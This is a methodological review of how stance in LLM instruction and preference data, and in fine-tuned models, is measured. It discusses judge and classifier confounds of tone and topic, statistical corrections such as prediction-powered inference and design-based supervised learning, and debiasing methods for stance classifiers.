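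This is partly because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues found that weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. But that doesn't explain why UltraFeedback had the greater effect. Training on it may have made the model refuse less often. On climate change, neutral answers fell by 0.18 with PPO and 0.24 with SimPO, nearly matching the rise in supportive ones. If many of the earlier neutral answers were refusals, as in WildChat, the model could have become more "supportive" just by answering the questions, even if no pair in UltraFeedback differed in stance.

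### Can a text support "elections and politics"?

Some of the topics make poor targets because it isn't clear what supporting or opposing them means. GPT-4o had to judge support for "racism", "elections and politics" and "family and relationship values". A text that condemns racism opposes it, but a judge might label the text supportive because it argues that racism is a serious problem.

Some of the targets given to the judge also differed from the positions Qwen had to defend. For family values, Qwen wrote one answer in favour of diverse and non-traditional relationships and another in favour of traditional families. Both answers can support the judge's target, "family and relationship values". For elections, Qwen defended democracy or authoritarian rule, but the judge's target was only "elections and politics".

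The effect appears in the same Llama model after DPO training with the opposing answers marked as chosen. If the labels worked as intended, "oppose" should rise and "support" should fall or stay level.

| Target given to the judge | Change in "support" | Change in "oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | +0.90 |
| Death penalty | −0.01 | +0.81 |
| Immigration | −0.06 | +0.46 |
| Elections and politics | +0.08 | +0.37 |
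| Family and relationship values | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Racism | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The results for the first three targets are as expected. For racism, however, training the model on answers meant to oppose it raised apparent support slightly more than opposition. The Qwen model fine-tuned on WildChat showed the same pattern, with increases of 0.17 in support and 0.08 in opposition. These models probably didn't become more racist by learning to oppose racism. Either the judge misread the target or some of the training answers didn't take the intended position, and the paper's overall figures don't show which. The results for models first trained on Alpaca don't show which either, because the paper prints identical changes in stance for Llama and Qwen on every topic, presumably a copying error.

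These ambiguous targets also affect the dataset profiles. The 67% for Alpaca combines all 11 topics, so it adds support for abortion to support for "family and relationship values". Separate figures for clearly worded claims would be easier to interpret because readers would know what each record was supposed to support.

### One judge for the data and the models

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning quickly aligns a model's stances with those in its training data. GPT-4o labeled the stances in both the data and the model's outputs, so any tendency to mistake tone for stance could appear in both and make the match look stronger than it is.

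For example, suppose the judge labels 30% of a collection of cheerful records "support", although none of them takes a position. A model fine-tuned on the collection learns to write cheerful neutral answers, and the judge labels 30% of those "support" too. Someone comparing the two rates could wrongly conclude that the model learned a position rather than a tone from its training data.

This could explain some of the resemblance between Alpaca and the models trained on it, but probably not all of it. The training experiments with controlled pairs show that models do learn overt positions, at least with DPO. A judge that responded only to tone would also have been unlikely to reach 92% agreement with people, unless the sample contained few texts whose tone and stance conflict.

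Having annotators label a few hundred dataset records and a few hundred model answers, using the same instructions, would be a better check than labels from a second model. The annotators should not see GPT-4o's labels and should mark refusals separately.

### Evidence that doesn't use stance labels

Bhatia and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that preference pairs differ little in values. The equal shares in one of them, *Value Imprint*, may be a product of its labels. The other two are more useful here because they don't depend on a stance classifier.

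In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for consistent differences between paired answers without deciding in advance what they might be. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each difference using a few of 32 features. GPT-5 described each feature in words after reading pairs in which that feature was strong. Because the embeddings covered only the answers, the subject of the request can't be mistaken for a property of one answer.

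They applied the method to seven preference datasets. In those where developers sampled the answers at random from language models, as is standard, the pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the assistant refused. This supports the claim that ordinary pairs rarely differ in stance and makes the alternative explanation for *Value Imprint*'s equal shares more plausible.

It doesn't show that the pairs have no differences in values, though. After Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from HH-RLHF, one common feature, found in 9% of the pairs, was whether an answer engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it. Engaging lowered an answer's predicted chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. Whether to help someone commit a crime is a question of values, even if the answers take no position on a policy.

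Suppose that in 9% of all pairs one answer refuses and the other engages, and that the refusal is preferred 57% of the time. The chosen side should then contain about 1.3 percentage points more refusals than the rejected side. If *Value Imprint* labelled the answers, and gave a label such as Duty/Accountability to those that discourage crime, that label should show a gap of roughly this size. Yet among Wisdom/Knowledge, Information Seeking and Justice, the largest published gap between the chosen and rejected shares is 0.13 points. The other four values together make up 32.69% of the chosen side and 32.71% of the rejected side.

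The estimate is approximate because the 9% comes from a filtered version of the dataset, and gaps among those four values could cancel out in their total. Still, the figures are what one would expect if a request to rob someone gets the same label whether the assistant helps or refuses. They give a reason to run the matched-pair test but can't replace it.

Movva and colleagues' method could also miss some differences in stance. It looks for features that recur across a dataset, so a disagreement about abortion that appears in only a handful of pairs would probably not get its own feature. The researchers note that embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. Embeddings may also be poor at separating opposite positions on the same subject. In predicting which answer people prefer, the 32 features achieve only about two thirds of a fully trained model's improvement over chance,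 so some of what annotators respond to remains unexplained.

In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, several features concern taking a position. In 23% of the pairs, one answer asserted a definite opinion where the other was more neutral. In 20%, one answer declined to express a personal opinion on a controversial topic and the other didn't. *Value Drifts* took its questions from PRISM, but PRISM wasn't one of the preference datasets whose pairs Bhatia and colleagues measured, so their finding of small differences in stance doesn't necessarily apply to preference data in general.

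*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models and found much more variation among the people. It also reports that existing ways of collecting preference data are inadequate for learning these differences because the candidate answers are too similar. If every answer offered to annotators reflects the same outlook, their choices can't show that they would have preferred a different one.

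This supports the view that chosen and rejected answers often express similar values. It is partly independent of Movva and colleagues' evidence because the two papers use different methods, but they share an author and the later one builds on the earlier one's ideas. Neither paper measures how much the answers differ in stance within the pairs that Bhatia and colleagues examined.

Zhang and colleagues responded by asking a model for candidate answers that differed from one another, and collected 233,319 comparisons this way. Movva and colleagues found that the resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains more differences in content and values than PRISM, and fewer in style. Community Alignment would therefore make a harder and more realistic positive control than answers in which an assistant declares its opinion. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible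 control, a dataset of preference pairs about values built from a large international values survey.

Even in Community Alignment, a difference in value labels between chosen and rejected answers may not reflect the annotators' values. Answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Since 75% of the annotators also described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, the difference is weak evidence that they opposed environmental protection.

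## How far can confounded labels distort a figure for a whole dataset?

An audit often reduces a dataset to one figure, such as the number of left-leaning texts for every right-leaning one. Most instruction data is not about politics, so texts that take a side are rare. If a classifier mislabels even a small share of the remaining texts as left- or right-leaning, these false labels can outnumber the correct left and right labels. If the false labels are mostly on one side, the figure can show a large imbalance in data that is evenly divided.

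### Rare positions in 100,000 texts

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 take a left-wing position and 1,000 take a right-wing one. Another 10,000 mention political subjects without taking a position, and the rest are about something else. The classifier correctly labels 80% of the texts on each side, but it also labels 15% of the mention-only texts "left" and 2% "right".

| Texts | Number | Labelled left | Labelled right |
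|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Right-wing | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Mention-only | 10,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Other subjects | 88,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,300 | 1,000 |

The audit would report 2.3 left-wing texts for every right-wing one, although the true numbers are equal. Overall accuracy would not reveal this error, because the classifier labels 97.9% of the texts correctly. But only 35% of its "left" labels are correct, compared with 80% of its "right" labels.

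The example uses invented error rates and assumes that the classifier never confuses left with right and never gives a political label to a text on another subject. The last assumption matters most, because so many of the texts are on other subjects. If the classifier labelled just 0.5% of those "left", the left count would rise by another 440.

Let *L*, *R* and *M* be the numbers of left-wing, right-wing and mention-only texts. If *r* is the recall on both sides, and *a* and *b* are the shares of mention-only texts labelled left and right, the reported ratio is

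(*rL* + *aM*) / (*rR* + *bM*).

The reported ratio always lies between the true ratio, *L*/*R*, and the ratio of the two leakage rates, *a*/*b*, which is 7.5 in the example. It gets closer to 7.5 as the positions become rarer. If the number of mention-only texts stayed the same, the reported ratio would be 1.2 with 10,000 texts on each side and 5.6 with 100 on each side.

The same errors can hide an imbalance or reverse it. If the dataset had 2,000 right-wing texts and 1,000 left-wing ones, the classifier would still count more on the left (2,300 to 1,800). The errors also distort comparisons between datasets. A second dataset with 1,000 texts on each side but only 2,000 mention-only texts would get a left-to-right ratio of 1.3, so the first would look much further left only because more of its texts mention politics.

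### Left and right in OLMo's training data

Ceron and colleagues report a left-to-right ratio of 6.28 for OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and 4.46 for its preference data. In the latest version of their study (2026), two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each sampled document left, neutral or right. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the non-neutral label was used. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma 4's label was used. This rule finds more political texts but also lets in false labels from either model. If each model wrongly labelled 1% of neutral texts left or right, the combined error rate on those texts would be between 1% and 2%.

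A second step labelled stance on eight policy issues. Its prompt specified that a merely related topic doesn't count and that unclear cases are neutral, so this step should remove some of the mention-only texts that the first step let through.

An earlier version of the study reports scores for each class in the first step, but they are for an older model, Llama 3.1, on 4,434 news articles.

| Class | Articles | Precision | Recall |
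|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,148 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Neutral | 2,659 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Right | 627 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

These scores imply that the model labelled roughly 15% of the neutral articles "left" and 5% "right", a ratio of about three to one. The reported ratio must lie between this error ratio and the true ratio, so errors like these could not produce a ratio of 6.28 from evenly divided data. If the true ratio were above 3, they would make the reported ratio too low. Ceron and colleagues also report that their classifier missed left-leaning texts, which would have the same effect.

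Even at the more lopsided rates in the 100,000-text example, an evenly split dataset would need 173 mention-only texts for every left-wing text to produce the 6.28 figure. So topic leakage would have to be very common and very one-sided to account for the whole imbalance. But nobody has measured that leakage on this instruction data, and rates from news articles may not apply to refusals or essays written to order.

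In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, the texts classified as left and right share 15 of their 20 most common topics. The other five on the left are climate change, LGBTQ people, affordable housing, public budgets, and racism on social media. The other five on the right are policing and courts, guns, Israel, markets and prices, and a group about crime, children and abortion. A classifier that went by topic would produce such differences, but so would an accurate one, because the two sides care about different things. The overlap suggests that the classifier doesn't decide by topic alone, but it doesn't show how many texts each side has on a shared topic.

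For the second step, Ceron and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on 200 hand-labelled documents. The last column of the table covers the fine-tuning data of the previous model, OLMo 2, and shows how many texts the second step classified as for and against each policy.

| Policy issue | Precision, Qwen / GPT | Recall, Qwen / GPT | OLMo 2 texts, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 304 / 9 |
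| Restrictive migration policy | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 17 / 87 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 17 / 56 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 72 / 12 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 181 / 15 |
| Liberal society | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 1,466 / 43 |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 44 / 108 |
| Law and order | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 51 / 115 |

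Precision averages 0.77 for Qwen and 0.78 for GPT. If these are averages over "support", "oppose" and "neutral", and nearly all the "neutral" labels are correct, about a third of the "support" and "oppose" labels are wrong. The scores are imprecise because each issue had only 8 to 40 documents on either side. More importantly, all 200 documents came from Dolma, a pre-training corpus, so they contain little of what makes instruction data hard to label.

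The OLMo 2 figures allow a rough check on the first step, which labelled 2,863 of 193,447 fine-tuning texts left and 242 right, a ratio of 11.8. If we add up the positions from the second step, using the study's own coding of each policy as left or right, we get 2,389 left and 208 right, a ratio of 11.5. If the first step had wrongly labelled many mention-only texts "left" and the stricter second step had returned them to neutral, the ratio should have fallen. It hardly changed, which is fairly good evidence against that explanation, unless both steps make the same mistakes.

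One issue, support for a "liberal society", accounts for 61% of the left-wing positions. The prompt defines it as civil rights, minority protections, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights. Without that issue, the ratio is 5.6. Two of the common topics in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data have keywords such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respect", which look like words from refusals. An assistant's refusal to write a racist joke may be counted as support for minority protections, and whether that makes the text left-wing depends more on the definition of left-wing than on the classifier's accuracy.

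Ceron and colleagues also checked their result without classifying any text, by counting documents from news outlets with a known political leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3. This agrees with the direction of the classifier's results, but all three are pre-training sets rather than instruction data. Part of the excess arises because most of the listed outlets lean left. In the earlier version of the study, weighting the documents to offset this lowered the left share for RefinedWeb to 62%.

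One strength of the 0.88 correlation between stances in the data and in the models is that a classifier's errors can't appear on both sides, as they can in *Value Drifts*, because the models' stances came from their own answers to statements in voting advice questionnaires. But the correlation covers only eight issues, and a single correlation of that size over eight points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98.

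It also mostly reflects direction. Ceron and colleagues score each issue as

(support − oppose) / (support + oppose).

For the OLMo 2 fine-tuning data, this gives scores between 0.71 and 0.94 on the four issues where support counts as left-wing and between −0.39 and −0.67 on the other four. A model that completely supported the first four policies and completely opposed the rest would correlate with these scores at 0.99. A high correlation therefore confirms that the data and the models lean the same way, but it is weak evidence of how far they lean. A classifier that exaggerated the left-wing share would still give positive scores on the first four issues and negative scores on the rest.

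The leftward imbalance is probably real, but its size is much less certain. Hand-labelling a sample of the instruction data would be the best way to check the ratio.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

If a researcher knows how often a classifier makes each kind of error, they can work back from the reported counts to the true ones. A confusion matrix records these rates. For the 100,000-text example, with all texts that take no position combined, it is:

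| Label | Truly left | Truly right | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 0% | 1.53% |
| Right | 0% | 80% | 0.20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 98.27% |

The 1.53% is the 1,500 false "left" labels divided by 98,000 texts. Write *A* for the matrix, **t** for the true counts and **m** for the reported counts. Then **m** = *A***t**, so **t** = *A*⁻¹**m**. In the example this means solving three equations, where *N* is the number of texts with no position:

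0.80*L* + 0.0153*N* = 2,300

0.80*R* + 0.0020*N* = 1,000

*L* + *R* + *N* = 100,000

With unrounded rates, the solution is *L* = 1,000, *R* = 1,000 and *N* = 98,000. The correction removes 1,500 false labels from the left count and 200 from the right, then scales both up to account for the positions the classifier missed.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, cite a correction of this sort from a 1970 paper on screening for bacteria in urine. They point out that such methods give the right answer only if the model of the errors is correct, and they consider a correct model implausible in much of social science.

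Topic is one reason to doubt it. Suppose half the mention-only texts are about climate change and half are about policing. The classifier labels 30% of the climate texts "left" and 4% of the policing texts "right", and makes no other errors on them. Across both topics, it labels 15% of the texts "left" and 2% "right", so one matrix with these rates still gives the correct totals for this dataset.

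The same matrix would give a wrong result for a second dataset that also has 1,000 texts on each side but has 9,000 mention-only texts about climate and 1,000 about policing. The classifier would label 3,500 texts left and 840 right, and the correction would change these counts to about 2,530 and 800, a ratio of more than three to one in evenly divided data. The matrix would fail in the same way if the researcher used it to compare climate texts with policing texts in the first dataset. A separate matrix for each topic would fix both problems, but each would need its own hand-labelled texts.

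Sampling error is just as serious. In 1,000 randomly chosen texts, the researcher should expect about ten left-wing texts, ten right-wing texts and 15 texts with no position that the classifier wrongly labelled "left". If the sample contains exactly 15 such errors among 980 texts with no position, the 95% interval for the error rate is 0.93% to 2.51%, or about 910 to 2,460 false "left" labels over the whole dataset. The upper figure is larger than the total number of "left" labels, so the corrected count could be negative.

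### Prediction-powered inference

Two newer methods combine the classifier's labels on every text with human labels on a random sample to estimate directly how far the classifier's total is off, without modelling the errors.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the classifier's average over the texts without human labels and subtract its average error on the texts that have them. With *N* unlabelled texts, *n* labelled ones, the classifier's label *f* and the human label *y*, the estimate is

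(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x̃*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ].

To measure the gap between left and right, score a left-wing text as 1, a right-wing text as −1 and everything else as 0. In the example, the classifier's average is 0.013, or 1,300 more left than right per 100,000 texts. In a random sample of 1,000 texts, its scores should add up to about 13 more than the human scores. Subtracting 0.013 brings the gap to zero. The 95% interval is

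estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²₍*f*−*y*₎/*n* + σ²₍*f*₎/*N*),

where the first variance is that of the classifier's errors and the second is that of its labels. When the classifier is accurate, its errors vary less than the human labels do, and the interval is narrower than one based on the human labels alone. In one of the applications, the researchers wanted to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 labelled images with this method and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, the saving was smaller, 764 labels compared with 900.

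The method allows error rates to differ across topics, because a random sample contains each topic in roughly its true proportion. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same distribution, so a correction estimated on WildChat can't be applied to Alpaca. A figure for one topic also needs enough labelled texts on that topic.

The classifier must also be independent of the labelled texts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the same data are used to train the model and to correct it, the errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow. Something similar can happen when a researcher adjusts an LLM annotator's prompt until it does well on the hand-labelled sample and then uses that sample for the correction. Using a separate set to write the prompt is safer.

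### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a related method for regressions in social science, in which the share of texts with a label is the simplest case. They first train a model *g* to predict the human label from the classifier's label and any other useful information about the text, such as its topic. They then give every text a corrected value,

*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/π)(*y* − *g*),

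where *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher chose it for labelling. Texts without a human label keep the prediction. For the others, the error counts 1/π times, to stand in for similar texts that nobody checked.

Suppose the researcher checks 150 of the 2,300 texts labelled "left", so π is about 0.065, and *g* is 0.35 for these texts. A checked text that really is left-wing gets a value of 10.3, and one that isn't gets −5.0. These values mean nothing for a single text, but the average value over the whole dataset is an unbiased estimate of the share of left-wing texts. To keep it unbiased, Egami and colleagues divide the data into parts and train *g* for each part on checked texts from the other parts.

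The main requirement is that every text has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen for human labelling. This is easy to arrange for an instruction dataset because the whole collection is available in advance. Researchers can check some kinds of text more often than others, but they cannot label only the texts that a keyword search finds, because the rest would have no chance of selection.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing text datasets with about 500 texts and 100 human labels each. The table shows three of them. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95%. The last three columns give the typical (root mean squared) error in percentage points.

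| Task | Model's accuracy | Coverage, model labels alone | Coverage, corrected | Error, model labels alone | Error, human labels alone | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction fixed the intervals in all three, though its estimates were only slightly more precise than those from the 100 human labels alone. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error because the model's mistakes happened to be nearly balanced, which a researcher wouldn't know without human labels. In a separate simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, only 40% of uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value.

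### How many human labels does a rare position need?

A sample of 100 labels is enough for fairly common categories, but 100 random texts from the political example would include only about one left-wing and one right-wing text. The table shows roughly the results we could expect from 1,000 human labels in that example. Its figures are numbers of texts per 100,000, and the true gap is zero.

| Method | Estimated gap, left minus right |
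|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,300 ± 110 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 0 ± 880 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | 0 ± 900 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | 0 ± 690 |
| Sample chosen by the classifier's label | 0 ± 480 |

The classifier alone gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. The original version of prediction-powered inference does slightly worse than ignoring the classifier, because the classifier's errors (2,100 texts) outnumber the texts that take a position (2,000). *PPI++* (2023) describes this weakness and introduces a version that weights the predictions according to their quality. In the example, this version would give the predictions about half their normal weight.

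Design-based supervised learning lets the researcher check a different share of the texts under each label. In the last row, the researcher checks 150 texts labelled "left", 50 labelled "right" and 800 labelled "neither". Most of the checks go to the "neither" group because it is so large that a few missed positions in the sample represent hundreds in the dataset. However, the sample will probably contain only about three missed positions, so the interval itself would be unreliable.

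Even ±480 is wide when each side has only 1,000 texts. Reducing it to ±200 would require human labels for roughly 5,200 texts chosen this way, or 16,000 chosen at random. The paid annotator in Ceron and colleagues' study earned €15 an hour and took 22 hours to label 200 documents on eight issues, or 6.6 minutes per document. At that speed, 1,000 texts would take 110 hours and cost €1,650, and 5,200 would take about 570 hours. A single left-or-right label on a short chatbot answer should be quicker.

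Researchers can do this kind of calculation before they start. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as human labels makes the required sample look smaller than it is. A small pilot study can supply the error rates.

Neither correction is always better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares them on four datasets with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers used at least 200 human labels because both methods became unstable below that number. Design-based supervised learning was usually closer to the result from labelling the whole dataset by hand. But on a misinformation dataset, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and human labels alone at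 every sample size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They estimated regression coefficients, so the results may differ for simple counts. It seems sensible to report the estimate from human labels alone next to any corrected one.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the earlier version of Ceron and colleagues' study, the two annotators' agreement on stance (κ) averaged 0.59 and was only 0.39 for liberal economic policy. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends one of the methods to imperfect human labels. But annotators can confuse topic with stance too. If they marked 5% of the 10,000 mention-only texts "left" and 1% "right", a perfectly executed correction would still yield 400 more left-wing texts than right-wing ones.

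## Which changes to classifiers and label schemes reduce the confounds?

Statistical corrections fix a dataset's totals but not its individual labels, so they don't help someone who wants to filter records or compare the two answers in a preference pair. To get better individual labels, researchers have retrained classifiers to rely less on tone and topic, or changed the question the annotator answers. Retraining has raised scores on tweets and comments. Changing the question takes fewer resources and seems better suited to instruction data, but there is very little evidence on how well it works.

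### A second network that corrects the labels

Warning a language model about sentiment didn't reliably reduce bias in its stance labels. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li and colleagues therefore trained a small RoBERTa model, which they call a calibration network, to correct the labels. Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 labels a text and generates an explanation for the label. The network then takes the text, label and explanation as input and outputs a new label.

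The network learns from human-labelled texts and two GPT-3.5 edits of each. One edit changes the words and emotions but keeps the stance, and therefore the original label. The other reverses the stance with as few changes as possible. The table compares the labels before and after correction. On SemEval-2016, F1 covers only "favour" and "against", which is probably why it is higher here than in the earlier table for the same prompt.

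| Model | Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Bias score before | Bias score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SemEval-2016 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 27.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2 | P-Stance | 80.8 | 85.0 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| Llama 2 | VAST | 67.3 | 79.6 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | SemEval-2016 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 18.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | P-Stance | 80.9 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | VAST | 70.1 | 80.0 | 16.3 | 13.3 |

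Both measures improved in every row, but a good deal of bias remains. On VAST, Llama 2's corrected labels have a higher bias score (19.9) than its uncorrected labels from a plain instruction (16.9). The bias score measures uneven recall of any kind, so its fall doesn't show how much tone leakage fell. Running the network on tone pairs would measure that directly.

The edited texts matter most when the network is applied to a target it wasn't trained on. For new SemEval targets, the full method raised GPT-3.5's F1 only from 71.5 to 72.5. When Li and colleagues left out the edited texts, F1 fell to 61.4, well below the uncorrected score, presumably because the network had learned patterns specific to the old targets.

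Training without the tone edits raised the bias score in all four comparisons on SemEval-2016 and VAST, and training without the stance reversals lowered F1 by 2 to 5 points. Training on stance reversals alone often produced more bias than training on no edits. For GPT-3.5 on VAST, the bias score was 26.5 with reversals alone and 17.3 with no edits. This may be because reversing a stance usually reverses the sentiment too, which strengthens the link between sentiment and stance that the researchers wanted to break.

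The method needs human-labelled texts for training, and the language model has to write out its reasoning for every text in the audit. Its results come from models that are now old.

### Subtracting what the text alone suggests

Target-blind baselines show that a classifier can often guess the stance from the text alone. CRAB, a model from 2022 described in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, estimates this guess and subtracts it. It has one branch that reads only the text, one that reads only the target and one that combines them. For each possible stance, its final score is

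score = *F*(text, target, combination) − *F*(text, constant, constant),

where *F* is log σ of the sum of its three inputs, and σ is the logistic function. The constants replace the branches that use the target.

Suppose a tweet contains the word "ridiculous", and the text-only branch gives "against" 2 and "for" 0. The combined branch detects that the ridicule is aimed at the target's opponents, and gives "against" 0 and "for" 1. If the target branch and the constants are all 0, the ordinary scores are −0.13 for "against" and −0.31 for "for", so an ordinary classifier would label the tweet "against". The text-only scores are −0.13 and −0.69. Subtracting them from the ordinary scores gives "against" 0 and "for" 0.38, so CRAB labels the tweet "for".

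The text alone can also be good evidence of stance, as in "I'm voting for Joe Biden", so subtracting it could remove useful information. To limit this, the researchers trained the text-only branch to predict stance but do badly at detecting whether the text mentions the target and whether it takes any stance toward it. They intended that branch to keep only the shortcuts.

The table gives results on the challenge sets described above. SSR is an earlier model that learns simplified steps of stance reasoning along with the stance.

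| Test set | BERT with target | SSR | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| No strong cues | 51.7 | 56.1 | 64.4 |
| Indirect opinions | 42.6 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| New target | 28.1 | 37.7 | 40.8 |
| Replaced target | 47.1 | 59.7 | 56.9 |
| Negated target | 17.4 | 17.6 | 18.0 |

CRAB improved most on tweets without strong cues, where a shortcut is least useful. Most of that gain came from the subtraction, since a version without the two related tasks scored 65.7 there. But CRAB failed almost completely on negated targets, so it still doesn't relate the text to the target properly. It also subtracts only what the text suggests, so the topic confound remains. The researchers note that always choosing the most common stance for each target would score about 67% on the original tweets, but leave that problem for later work.

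### Learning from texts with missing words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection*, try to remove associations that BERT learned during pretraining. They train an ordinary stance classifier, then blank out some of the words in each text, sparing those related to the target, and have the language model T5 fill the gaps. The classifier labels the new texts, and those with the same label as the original become positives for contrastive learning, while the others become negatives.

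In a second round, contrastive training pulls the original's numerical representation towards the positives and pushes it away from the negatives. The model pays a penalty of

max(0, 1 + average distance to positives − average distance to negatives),

which reaches zero once the negatives are, on average, at least 1 further away than the positives.

With new training texts and contrastive training, F1 rose from a BERT baseline of 0.624 to 0.683 on SemEval-2016, from 0.600 to 0.651 on a corpus of arguments and from 0.653 to 0.728 on VAST. Most of the gain on the first two came from the new texts. When Zhang and colleagues added them without contrastive training, the model scored 0.672 and 0.634.

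This study is weaker evidence about confounds than the other two because it reports accuracy but doesn't measure bias. The method also uses the original classifier to label the new texts. If that classifier labels angry texts "against", it will label T5's angry texts the same way, and the second round of training will reinforce the mistake.

### What edited training texts can't remove

Adding edited texts to the training data can break a link between tone and stance if the edits are good. In the earlier example, 450 of the 500 texts that oppose assisted dying are angry, and 450 of the 500 mention-only texts are calm, so a classifier that uses only tone labels 90% of them correctly. If the researcher adds a copy of each text, rewritten in the opposite tone but with the same label, that classifier's accuracy drops to 50%. If 9% of the edits leave the tone unchanged, its accuracy is 53.6%, so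 a few failures do little harm. In the calibration study, three researchers judged that about 9% of the tone edits and 11% of the stance reversals failed.

A model can also learn to recognise edited text. The SemEval training set has 304 tweets against atheism and 92 in favour. If GPT-3.5 rewrites each one to reverse its stance, the machine-written tweets are 304 in favour and 92 against. A model could then get 77% of the combined set right by answering "in favour" whenever the style is GPT-3.5's and "against" otherwise. Adding edits that change only the tone, and so keep the label, splits the machine-written tweets evenly, so GPT-3.5's style no longer predicts their stance. But the human-written tweets would still mostly oppose atheism. Li and colleagues used both kinds of edit, which should help, but they didn't test whether their network had learned the style.

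Editing training texts to vary one cue leaves the others in place. For example, training on calm and angry versions of each text doesn't stop a classifier from relying on sarcasm, hashtags or the side usually taken on each topic. *CoBA* (2025) describes a way to create training texts that counter several cues at once, but its experiments cover film reviews and natural language inference, not stance.

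Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modeling Human-Like Cognition for Stance Detection* (2026), still list spurious correlations with superficial features as a main challenge. *PAST-TIDE* (2026) presents a model that adjusts its internal normalisation to each topic to help it transfer between topics. Salah (2026) found that standard fine-tuning systematically missed the rarer neutral class, so Salah repeated neutral examples and gave their errors more weight. Albalawi and colleagues report that similar changes by one team in the Arabic competition improved the average over all three labels but lowered the scores on "favour" and "against".

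Fine-tuning can also make a strong language model worse on new targets. Alamr, Alqaeri and Aldahlawi (2026), in *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026*, tested this by holding out each of three targets in turn. Fine-tuning lowered one Gemma 4 model's score from 84.4 to 83.8. Giving a larger Gemma 4 model a short factual description of the target raised its score from 86.5 to 86.9. Both changes are small, but adding a description is much easier than retraining.

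### Asking several questions instead of one

Some stance prompts create the confound themselves. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* uses a prompt that allows only "favor" or "against", so every text that only mentions the target must get a wrong label. The base prompt in *MoPrO-SD* (2026) lists "emotions, and tone" as signs of stance and treats pro-target keywords as support. A model that follows these instructions will sometimes confuse tone and topic with stance.

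A neutral option helps, but it can cover very different texts. *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (2023) includes prompts that separate "neutral" from "unrelated", whereas the competition's baseline prompt puts neutral, unrelated and unclear tweets under "none". Neutral texts are also harder to classify in some datasets than in others. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 82.1 on neutral texts in VAST, its best class there. In another dataset, its F1 was 58.7 on neutral texts and about 80 on the other two classes.

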